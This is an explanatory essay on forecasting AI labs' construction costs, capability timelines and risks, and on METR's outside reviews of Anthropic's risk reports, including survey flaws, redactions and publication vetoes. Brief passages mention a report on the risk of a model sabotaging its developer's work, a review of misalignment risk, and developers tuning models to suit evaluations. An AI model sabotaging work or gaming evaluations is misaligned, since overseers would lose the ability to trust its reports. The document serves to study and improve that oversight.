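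A record of past delays was available. Atif Ansar, a co-author of Flyvbjerg's and co-founder of Foresight Works, says in Fierce Network's *Optimism could kill the data center boom* that nine out of ten data centres are late, by 34 percent on average. Adding 34 percent to the eight months that remained in November 2025 would have moved the projection to late September 2026. Adding it to the entire schedule, which began with land clearing in May 2024, would have moved the projection to spring 2027. The estimated opening fell between these dates, so a forecaster using this figure needs to know which stage of a project it applies to.

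Analysts also disagree about how common delays are. The firm Sightline Climate estimates that 30 to 50 percent of the AI data centres planned for the United States in 2026 will be late or cancelled (TechSpot, 2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis disputes such claims. Its forecast of how much capacity the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent in six months.

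These findings are compatible because a forecast that leaves out doubtful sites from the start will hardly change when they fail to appear. Of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 by Sightline's count, only about 5 were under construction. *MEED's Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* similarly found that 526 of 583 projects announced in 2025 had not reached construction. A reference class that treats announcements as decisions to build will wrongly count projects that were only announced as construction failures. *SynMax's Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) offers a better starting point for dates. It uses 138 US projects to give planners the earliest, median and latest dates on which a site is likely to open, though its finding of faster construction covers only projects that broke ground.

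Costs are much harder for outsiders to check than dates. In Epoch AI's record of Abilene, each building adds the same 3.9 billion dollars, for a total of 31.2 billion. These are estimates of what such a building should cost, so they would be the same even if the builder had paid twice as much. Cleanview quotes Crusoe's chief executive as saying its data centres cost 19.2 billion dollars per gigawatt including gas plants, compared with 9 to 11 billion for a typical site without chips. Without the original budget, outsiders can't tell whether the 19.2 billion includes an overrun.

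Epoch AI published its revision with the date and the reason, so others can measure its error. A lab could require anyone who forecasts its construction costs to do the same.

### What has a comparable past

AI developers would have better reason than the A-Train forecaster to claim that their projects are unique, though the claim is much more convincing for some parts of a lab's budget than for others. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is faster than any railway has grown.

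Past projects provide a usable cost record for buildings and power equipment. The cost of building ordinary data centres rose by an average of 5.5 percent in 2025, according to an index by the consultancy Turner & Townsend, reported by iAfrica. AI data centres in the United States cost 7 to 10 percent more to build than comparable ordinary ones. Forecasters can adjust for differences of that size.

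Some sites combine familiar buildings with unfamiliar power systems. Abilene has its own gas turbines, and Cleanview cites reporting that problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter. Records also exist for past projects that used new technology. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) cites a Rand Corporation study of 44 chemical plants that used new processes. The plants cost more than twice their initial estimates, and a year after start-up about half were producing less than 75 percent of their intended output. If a lab argues that its power system is too new to compare with ordinary data centres, the forecaster can compare it with these plants, and the uplift will be larger.

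Training runs are harder to compare because the price of computing changes quickly. Tech Jack Solutions, citing Epoch AI, reports that the performance of AI chips per dollar improves by 37 percent a year. After two years, the same computation costs about 53 percent of what it did, so a lab that reused its old price would overestimate the cost by almost 90 percent. A lab can still use a reference class, because it records how far past estimates were wrong, and those errors can be compared even when prices and sizes have changed.

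The forecaster estimates price and quantity separately. Suppose a team plans a run of 200 million chip-hours at the current contract price of 2.50 dollars an hour, for a total of 500 million dollars. Suppose also that, because of hardware failures and restarts, the lab's past runs used 1.2 times their planned chip-hours at the median and 1.5 times at the 80th percentile. The P50 budget is then 600 million dollars and the P80 budget is 750 million. These figures are invented, but a lab that keeps accounts of its own runs could replace them with real ones.

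This works only if the errors do not grow with the size of the run, which the lab can check by comparing its small runs with its large ones. If the ratio of actual to planned chip-hours has risen from 1.1 to 1.5 as runs have grown, the forecaster should not use the average for an even larger run. An outsider cannot make that check without the lab's accounts, so the forecaster's contract has to include access to them.

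The record of how long the chips stay useful is even shorter. In Epoch AI's model of a typical 1-gigawatt data centre, the yearly cost is about 13 billion dollars if the IT equipment lasts three years and 7 billion if it lasts seven. Companies have not yet owned the newest chips long enough to know which is closer. The forecaster should give decision makers both figures, since choosing one would hide most of the uncertainty.

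Revenue is the hardest to forecast from past cases. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite an analysis in which more than 80 percent of start-ups missed their market-share targets, but a forecaster who relied on that record would have been badly wrong about ChatGPT. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the outside view can miss unprecedented results, which for a lab's revenue could mean a great success or a collapse.

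A lender can still work out how large a shortfall the lab could survive. Suppose a lab forecasts revenue of 40 billion dollars a year and is considering a contract to pay 30 billion a year for computing power. Even if it had no other costs, it would need 75 percent of its forecast revenue to make those payments. Most of the 61 railways attracted less than 75 percent of their forecast passengers. AI customers differ from railway passengers, and demand may well exceed the lab's forecast, but the lender should ask for evidence of that before the lab signs the contract.

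## Forecasting capability, and whether outsiders have done it better

Forecasters predict what a lab's next model will be able to do by extending a measured trend, polling panels of experts and skilled forecasters, or modeling how AI will speed up its own development. Construction records are little help with this. Outsiders have used all three methods and have published enough dated predictions for others to grade them. People with no stake in the labs have often expected too little progress, which weakens the case for replacing a lab's own forecasters.

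### Extending a trend

The best-known trend is the growth of what METR calls time horizons. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

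P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely among tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it completed about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to the material, so their times are closer to those of a new contractor than to those of an employee who knows the project.

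A forecaster can estimate when models will reach a target horizon from the current horizon and the doubling time d. The wait is d × log₂(target / current). Suppose a lab's best model has a horizon of four hours, and the lab has decided that it needs stronger safeguards at 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. That is a 40-fold increase, or 5.3 doublings. The lab has 37 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, roughly the average pace from 2019 to 2025, and 21 months if it doubles every four.

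METR's latest figures show an even shorter doubling time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months and puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. At that rate, the lab in the example would have 19 months. A lab that already had a 40-hour model would need only two more doublings, or about seven months.

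The current horizon is quite uncertain. METR (2026) warned in March that its suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that estimates could often be off by a factor of two in either direction. At four months per doubling, the wait is 25 months if the four-hour model's true horizon is two hours, and 17 months if it is eight. The range was wider for the strongest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November update added longer tasks.

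The doubling time is steadier, at least when analysts reuse the same tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that it changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Changing the tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. That revision alone would bring the projected date of a 160-hour horizon forward from 19 months away to under 16.

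*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95 percent interval of 3.7 to 5.1, if growth is exponential, but other curves fit the data about as well and give different forecasts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so models crossed that range easily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted across the easy range could overstate later growth, but time horizons have kept growing quickly well beyond it.

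Choosing the target involves the most judgment. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when a lab would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo had assumed that this required a three-year horizon at 80 percent reliability, but he cut that to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, the change brings the date forward by about six months. The change may well have been sensible, but an independent forecaster should fix the target before calculating, as with a reference class. Targets of months or years are also hard to interpret. METR (2026) points out that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration.

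### Polling a panel

A panel forecast starts with a question that later events can settle, such as the best score on a named test by a named date. The organisers recruit specialists and often superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. Each person gives a probability or a range, and the organisers usually report the median because a few extreme answers don't move it much. When the date arrives, they compare the answers with the outcome.

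The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, so some of its members have a stake in the labs.

Polling works even for questions where nobody has measured a trend, such as whether a regulator will block a launch. But a median cannot correct an error that the whole panel shares, and it conceals disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in the panel's late 2025 survey, the median expert expected AI to reach 33 percent on a hard programming test by the end of 2030, while the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60 percent.

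### Modelling AI's effect on its own development

Extrapolation assumes that progress will continue as before, which may be wrong if AI does more and more of the research. Some forecasters therefore model how that would affect the pace of progress.

They begin with the help AI gives today. Suppose it doubles the speed of a lab's programmers, adding 1 to a normal speed of 1. Suppose also that the added speed doubles every five months, and that the lab could do without human programmers once total speed reached 20. The added speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

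The modeller then estimates how much research as a whole speeds up when programming gets faster. Research speeds up less than programming does, because experiments also need computing power and somebody has to choose which ones to run. Finally, the modeller lets the faster research produce better AI, which speeds up research again. Suppose a milestone is 24 months away at the ordinary pace. If AI makes overall progress 1.7 times faster and that factor stays constant, the milestone arrives in 14 months. If the factor rises steadily from 1.7 to 3 over the course of the work, it arrives in 10 to 11 months.

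The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, maintains a model of this kind that recently failed an important test. In August 2026, the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be making overall progress at least 1.7 times as fast in November. METR then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as a factor of 1.7, which is close to 2 to the power 0.8.

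The forecasters responded within days. Kokotajlo had given even odds that an AI able to replace a lab's human researchers would arrive before 2029. He and his co-authors now thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. The runs of their model that matched the factor of 1.7 had a median arrival date of February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. One new and very uncertain estimate of present conditions had moved the forecast by a year or more.

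AI systems can also apply any of these methods, and an independent forecaster may find them useful for collecting past cases. But the labs build the most capable systems, and a lab that uses its own model to forecast when the next threshold will arrive is not getting an outside estimate. Using models from several rival labs would help only partly, since all the labs benefit when investors expect rapid progress.

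### How the panels did

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists predicted AI progress. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 2 percent, and the specialists at about 9 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. This miss alone would prove little, but the institute found that both groups had also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

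The institute's newer panel made the same kind of error over a much shorter period. In a survey that ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14 percent in 2026. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, the level the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. Progress was faster than the panel expected, but the scores exaggerate how much faster, because the section had only 15 problems and the gap between 14 and 33 percent is about three of them. According to a comment on the institute's post, earlier models had solved three different problems between them, though none had solved more than one.

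Forecasters who follow AI closely did better. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, began collecting predictions for 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI published the results.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
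| Cybench, hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecast was almost exactly right about mathematics, too high for software repairs and too low for the other three. The largest miss was on revenue. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of 4.7 billion dollars, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was nearer 6.4 billion. Correcting that would not have been enough. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling 6.4 billion gives 19.2 billion, still far below the outcome.

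Respondents also underestimated one serious risk. The median respondent gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear danger to High during the year, and OpenAI did so.

Half of these respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Many were therefore not neutral, since rapid progress would support their cause or reputation, yet the respondents still underestimated revenue by almost half. People who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

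Even forecasters with strong records soon had to revise their predictions. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50 percent time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, she had joined METR and thought this forecast was much too low. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is one working week, it had reached the top of her January range by autumn, though METR had changed its tasks since her forecast.

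Some AI capabilities improve so quickly that forecasting panels have little time to correct themselves. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest section of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best AI score on it was about 5 percent. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026. If a panel asked about the test once a year, most of that rise could have happened between two surveys.

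### AI 2027 and its rivals

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, makes the opposite error in several places. It describes, month by month, how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo, who led the work, had left OpenAI the year before, so the scenario came from outside the labs but drew on experience inside one.

Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, so nine months of real time had covered roughly six months of their scenario. They had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, and it reached only 74.5 percent. They had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research. But OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion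 they had predicted.

The authors graded their own predictions and chose the less flattering of two methods. They averaged the categories, when averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 percent. They also disclosed an error in a published graph. Time horizons at 80 percent reliability were growing at 0.66 times the pace in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace their model had produced. By July 2026, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised the overall figure to about 75 percent. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

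FutureSearch, a forecasting company, studied the same models as Kokotajlo and his co-authors in 2025, but predicted that AI would surpass the best programmers at the labs in 2032, while the scenario had this happening in March 2027. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* explains that it expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow progress. For most of 2025 its forecast seemed the more accurate one. By January 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median to late 2029, and Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, had moved his to early 2032. Both brought their medians forward by about a year and a half in April, and FutureSearch moved its forecast to 2031.

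Nobody can yet judge how accurate these dates are, but they show how far careful people can disagree when they use much the same evidence, and how quickly they change their minds. A lab planning two years ahead would have received very different advice from Lifland in January and in November 2026. A good forecaster should revise a forecast when the evidence is surprising, but a lab needs to know when the forecast was last revised and what evidence would change it again.

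### What lab leaders predicted

Leaders of AI labs have more private information than any panel, but their public predictions include clear misses. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. By then, the best model METR had measured could complete five-hour software tasks about half the time, which is impressive but far from what Musk had described.

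In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within about a year. Six months later AI was writing far less than 90 percent of the world's code. That autumn Amodei said the prediction had come true within Anthropic, but he had not limited it to Anthropic when he made it.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that 2026 would probably bring systems able to "figure out novel insights". By April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that was 27 years old. Altman's forecast reasonably counts as correct, though "novel insights" is so loose that a much weaker system might also have qualified.

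Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave a more precise estimate in April 2026, saying competitors could match Mythos within six to eighteen months. By September 1, less than five months later, OpenAI had given Astra its Critical rating. If that rating counts as matching Mythos, Graham overestimated how long competitors would take, even though he was an insider with access to the strongest model.

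Other predictions cannot be compared directly. Altman agreed with the economist Tyler Cowen that two or three people using AI would run a billion-dollar company within about two and a half years, and thought it could happen sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated when at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth 10 billion dollars, which is a much stricter test. The median expert gave even odds of this happening by the end of 2032, and both forecasts could easily be right.

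### The cost of excluding insiders

Suppose a lab needs 18 months to build the safeguards for a capability threshold. An insider expects a model to cross it in 20 months, and an outside panel expects 36. If the lab listens to the panel, it can wait 18 months before starting. If it waits and the insider is right, the safeguards will be 16 months late.

This is a serious problem for the proposal to replace insiders. The institute's panels had no launch to protect, but the dates they forecast for AI benchmarks were too late, which is the error that suits a sponsor in safety planning. A lab that uses forecasters with no stake in the outcome removes one reason for error, but may also lose knowledge that would have prevented a larger one. A lab that had replaced a well-informed insider with the median superforecaster of 2022 would have been worse prepared for 2025.

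However, the records seem to be stronger evidence of insiders' forecasting skill than they are. The leaders' predictions were public statements, and predicting rapid progress helps people who want investment. Labs rarely publish the forecasts they use to schedule safeguards. In the case OpenAI has disclosed, Astra showed signs of Critical abilities before the framework update that was supposed to come first, so insiders can also underestimate how soon dangerous abilities will arrive.

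None of these records compares lab employees with outsiders on the same questions at the same time. The nearest comparison is between specialists and superforecasters, and it favours the specialists. On the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel, the two groups usually give similar answers, but when they differ, the specialists tend to predict more progress. That is a reason to choose forecasters who know the field, many of whom have never worked for a lab.

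Famous predictions are also a selected sample. Suppose 40 executives each name a bold date, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is about 98.5 percent, and people will quote whoever was right for years. Someone who predicts rapid progress every year will look perceptive whenever progress is rapid, whether or not they used private information.

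A complete list of predictions gives a fairer picture. The annual State of AI Report has graded all 69 of its forecasts for the years since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Even this record is hard to judge without knowing how difficult the predictions were. A lab comparing insiders with outsiders would have to give both groups the same questions in advance and keep all the answers.

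### Benchmarks and useful work

Another defence of the cautious forecasters is that they underestimated test scores rather than AI's usefulness. Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR staff judged none of the designs useful. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

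*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to measure the gap between benchmark results and real research work, using data from inside two labs. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability for the best models on September 1. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for real research work and 177 times Google's, which implies that the labs' estimates are about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when he compares the same models on both measures.

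The size of this gap is doubtful. Naam discusses several objections: his benchmark index may be a poor choice, Anthropic may be further ahead, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Employees may also give models the work they find hardest, which would lower the success rate. But even a gap several times smaller would matter to an investor who assumes that a model with a one-week horizon can do a week of an employee's work.

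However, respondents to the 2025 survey underestimated revenue, its most direct measure of economic value, by far more than any of the benchmarks. A forecaster who had cut the revenue estimate because benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness would have made it less accurate. Companies may pay for tools that work unreliably, or the tools may be more useful than tests of unsupervised work suggest.

The defence also matters less for safety than for fundraising. A hacker who can try an attack a hundred times does not need a model with an employee's reliability or judgment. The 2025 survey underestimated AI in hacking and biological risk, both of which safety policies are supposed to cover.

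### Sharing what insiders know

If outsiders underestimate progress because they lack information, a lab can share that information without letting its own staff decide the final estimate. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 while the Forecasting Research Institute's survey was still open, so some OpenAI employees had presumably seen strong programming results when the panel was predicting 14 percent. A forecaster with access to those results could have corrected the estimate without knowing anything about OpenAI's plans or owning shares in the company.

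METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the best trial of this arrangement so far. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked on its usual terms, unpaid but with free use of the company's models.

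The resulting estimate was higher than most outsiders had expected. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on an index that combines many tests had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may be smaller in messier work.

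METR also could not freely examine Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic could remove any private information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and where they depended on the missing evidence. Other forecasters could use its estimate, as the AI Futures Project did within a week, but could not check how METR had reached it.

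When METR included models from all developers rather than only Anthropic's, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier rate. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. These explanations imply different forecasts for Anthropic's next model, and a forecaster who saw only the company's own data might not have noticed the discrepancy.

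## Checking a lab's own estimate of capability and risk

METR's work on the pace of research at Anthropic produced a new estimate. More often, outsiders receive a lab's existing estimate with some of the evidence and judge whether the evidence supports it. They could not have made the estimate themselves, because it depends on private tests and on what employees notice when they use the model. In May 2026, METR published a detailed review of this kind, covering one section of Anthropic's February risk report.

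Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. The danger is that AI could speed up science and engineering so much that a government, a company or the AI systems themselves suddenly gain enormous power. The rating applied to Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, and to its weaker models.

### The evidence behind "very low"

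Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at the company, and so was far from automating AI research as a whole. Anthropic also used AI research as an early proxy for other fields, so it counted a model that could not automate AI research as safe in energy or weapons development too. Both conclusions therefore depended on the comparison with an entry-level researcher.

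Anthropic had tests for that comparison, but they were largely too easy for the model. It reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set. On another it scored 0.613, and only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The company also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought, with low confidence, that the pace had been fairly steady.

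The argument therefore depended mostly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether, with better tools and supporting software, the model had a more than 50 percent chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the risk report, none of them thought so. Staff said that the model could not manage a week of ambiguous work by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. But their median estimate was that it had raised productivity by 100 percent, which seems hard to reconcile with their answers about replacing an entry-level researcher.

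### Problems with the survey

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* grades each problem as minor, significant or critical. A critical problem is one likely to affect the report's main conclusion, and METR found none.

One significant problem was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at one in a thousand had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45 percent. The answers were adequate for deciding whether the model met a 50 percent threshold, but they could not support a rating of very low risk, because they would have been the same if every respondent had believed the chance was 40 percent. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

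Five of the 16 initially gave an answer that implied more risk. Anthropic messaged those five directly to clarify what they meant. It then reported that the five had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

Asking again is reasonable when people may have misread a question, but asking only those who gave high answers skews the result even if every conversation is neutral. Suppose four of the 16 misread the question, and two answer too high and two too low. Following up only on the high answers corrects the first two mistakes but not the other two, so the final count understates the staff's concern.

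METR also worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a follow-up conversation than in a survey. It saw no reason to think these conversations had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had received only summaries of them. It graded this problem as minor.

One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but counted the missing answer as a no in its risk report. METR more accurately wrote that fifteen participants put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-ups and one did not directly answer. METR (2026) listed the miscount as a significant problem in its original review. One answer hardly changes the overall result, but readers of the public report had no way to discover the mistake, which METR learned of only by corresponding with Anthropic.

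The survey's wording also leaned towards ruling the capability out. The title named ASL-4, the company's next safety level, and the first sentence described staff's answers as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this framing a minor problem and recommended neutral wording.

METR also graded the sample size as a minor problem. If the 16 staff surveyed had been a random sample and all had answered no, as many as 17 percent of staff could still have held the opposite view, at the 95 percent confidence level. But Anthropic had picked them to cover a mix of roles. A larger sample would measure staff opinion more precisely, but that opinion could still be wrong. METR's earlier trials with programmers had made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their own work. People can misjudge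 the effect in either direction, so this makes the survey less informative but doesn't show that the answers were too low.

Even a perfect survey would have left two further problems. First, AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Second, METR wanted an argument for treating AI research as an early proxy for other fields. It thought the assumption was probably right, but said it lacked the expertise in weapons and computer security to investigate it deeply.

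### The verdict

METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research in any field. But it judged that "the evidence presented in the report is inadequate to establish this", and it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on that evidence.

METR was persuaded largely by outside evidence. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used it for months without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. Anthropic's private answers, which included examples of the model's mistakes, also pointed towards lower risk, but METR did not find them sufficient. It remained uncertain about Anthropic's premise that a model unable to fully automate research poses little risk of this kind.

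METR agreed with Anthropic's rating but found the evidence inadequate, so the company's defenders and critics can both cite METR accurately. The criticism of the evidence matters more to anyone deciding whether to trust the company's next rating, because the next model will have different abilities and Anthropic may use the same method.

METR's original review describes its test results and the lack of alarming reports as evidence that appeared after the model's release, so neither could have informed the decision to launch. METR began the review on March 6 and published it on May 8. By then Anthropic had announced the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the rating nor the review covered.

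### What METR could see and publish

Anthropic gave a small METR team a private supplement to the report, including the survey questions, and let them question staff in a shared chat channel. METR also drew on private material from its March review (METR, 2026) of a separate report on the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging the company's work. That material included five passages missing from the public version of the sabotage report.

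Anthropic and METR had a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed nothing. It could also veto publication. METR attributed this power to the pilot stage of the process and wanted to end it, so that Anthropic would control only redactions.

Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. This made it harder for Anthropic to block publication quietly, because people would have asked what had happened to the review. But a reviewer who knows that the lab has a veto may soften a draft without being asked, and readers could not tell this from a statement that the lab removed nothing. METR's criticism was blunt enough to make serious softening unlikely here.

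METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the private evidence out of its report. In an earlier pilot in 2025, Anthropic gave METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. Having an outsider check this is useful because a lab can make a weak argument look stronger by withholding the evidence against it.

After sharing its criticisms, METR expected Anthropic to clarify that one respondent had never directly answered the question and to describe the assumed software improvements as "modest", the word used in the survey. METR published one review of the report as received and another that took the expected edits into account. If it had published only the second, readers would not have learned that the report had miscounted an answer. The edits would describe the survey more accurately but could not improve the survey itself, and METR reached the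 same verdict in both reviews.

### More access and more redactions

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers a revised threshold for automated AI research and changes to redaction and review. The company raised its rating of the risk from automated research from very low to low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page document, says the company holds this rating with noticeably less conviction because the model had outgrown its best task-based tests.

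The August report also contains a review by Claude, the company's own model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi shares one of the review's concerns, that developers who know what they will measure are likely to manage their models to suit the measurement. The objection is good, but a model that the lab trains is not an independent reviewer.

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report on different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the section on misalignment, meaning AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version, called their review relatively lightweight, and expected different terms in future. METR's review of the other section accompanied its larger investigation of the pace of research at Anthropic.

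| METR's review | Material available | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report (published in May) | Private supplement, answers to questions, material from an earlier review | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| Misalignment, August report (published in October) | Internal version of the report | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
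| Automated research, August report, with the wider investigation (published in November) | Private version of the report and extensive other private data | Redaction, which METR could disclose | Most of the evidence METR found most informative in the wider investigation |

A review with fewer redactions isn't necessarily more open. Anthropic made no redactions when METR had seen relatively little, and made the most when METR had seen the most. METR reports that the redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers, which is a legitimate aim for a safety-minded lab but also serves a lab's interest in keeping information from competitors.

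The wider access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

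The difference between 1.97 and 2 is only 1.5 percent. The interval around METR's later estimate was far wider, so measurements of this kind cannot show whether the company was above or below 2. The public wording accurately described the central estimate, but it made a near tie sound like a clear result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

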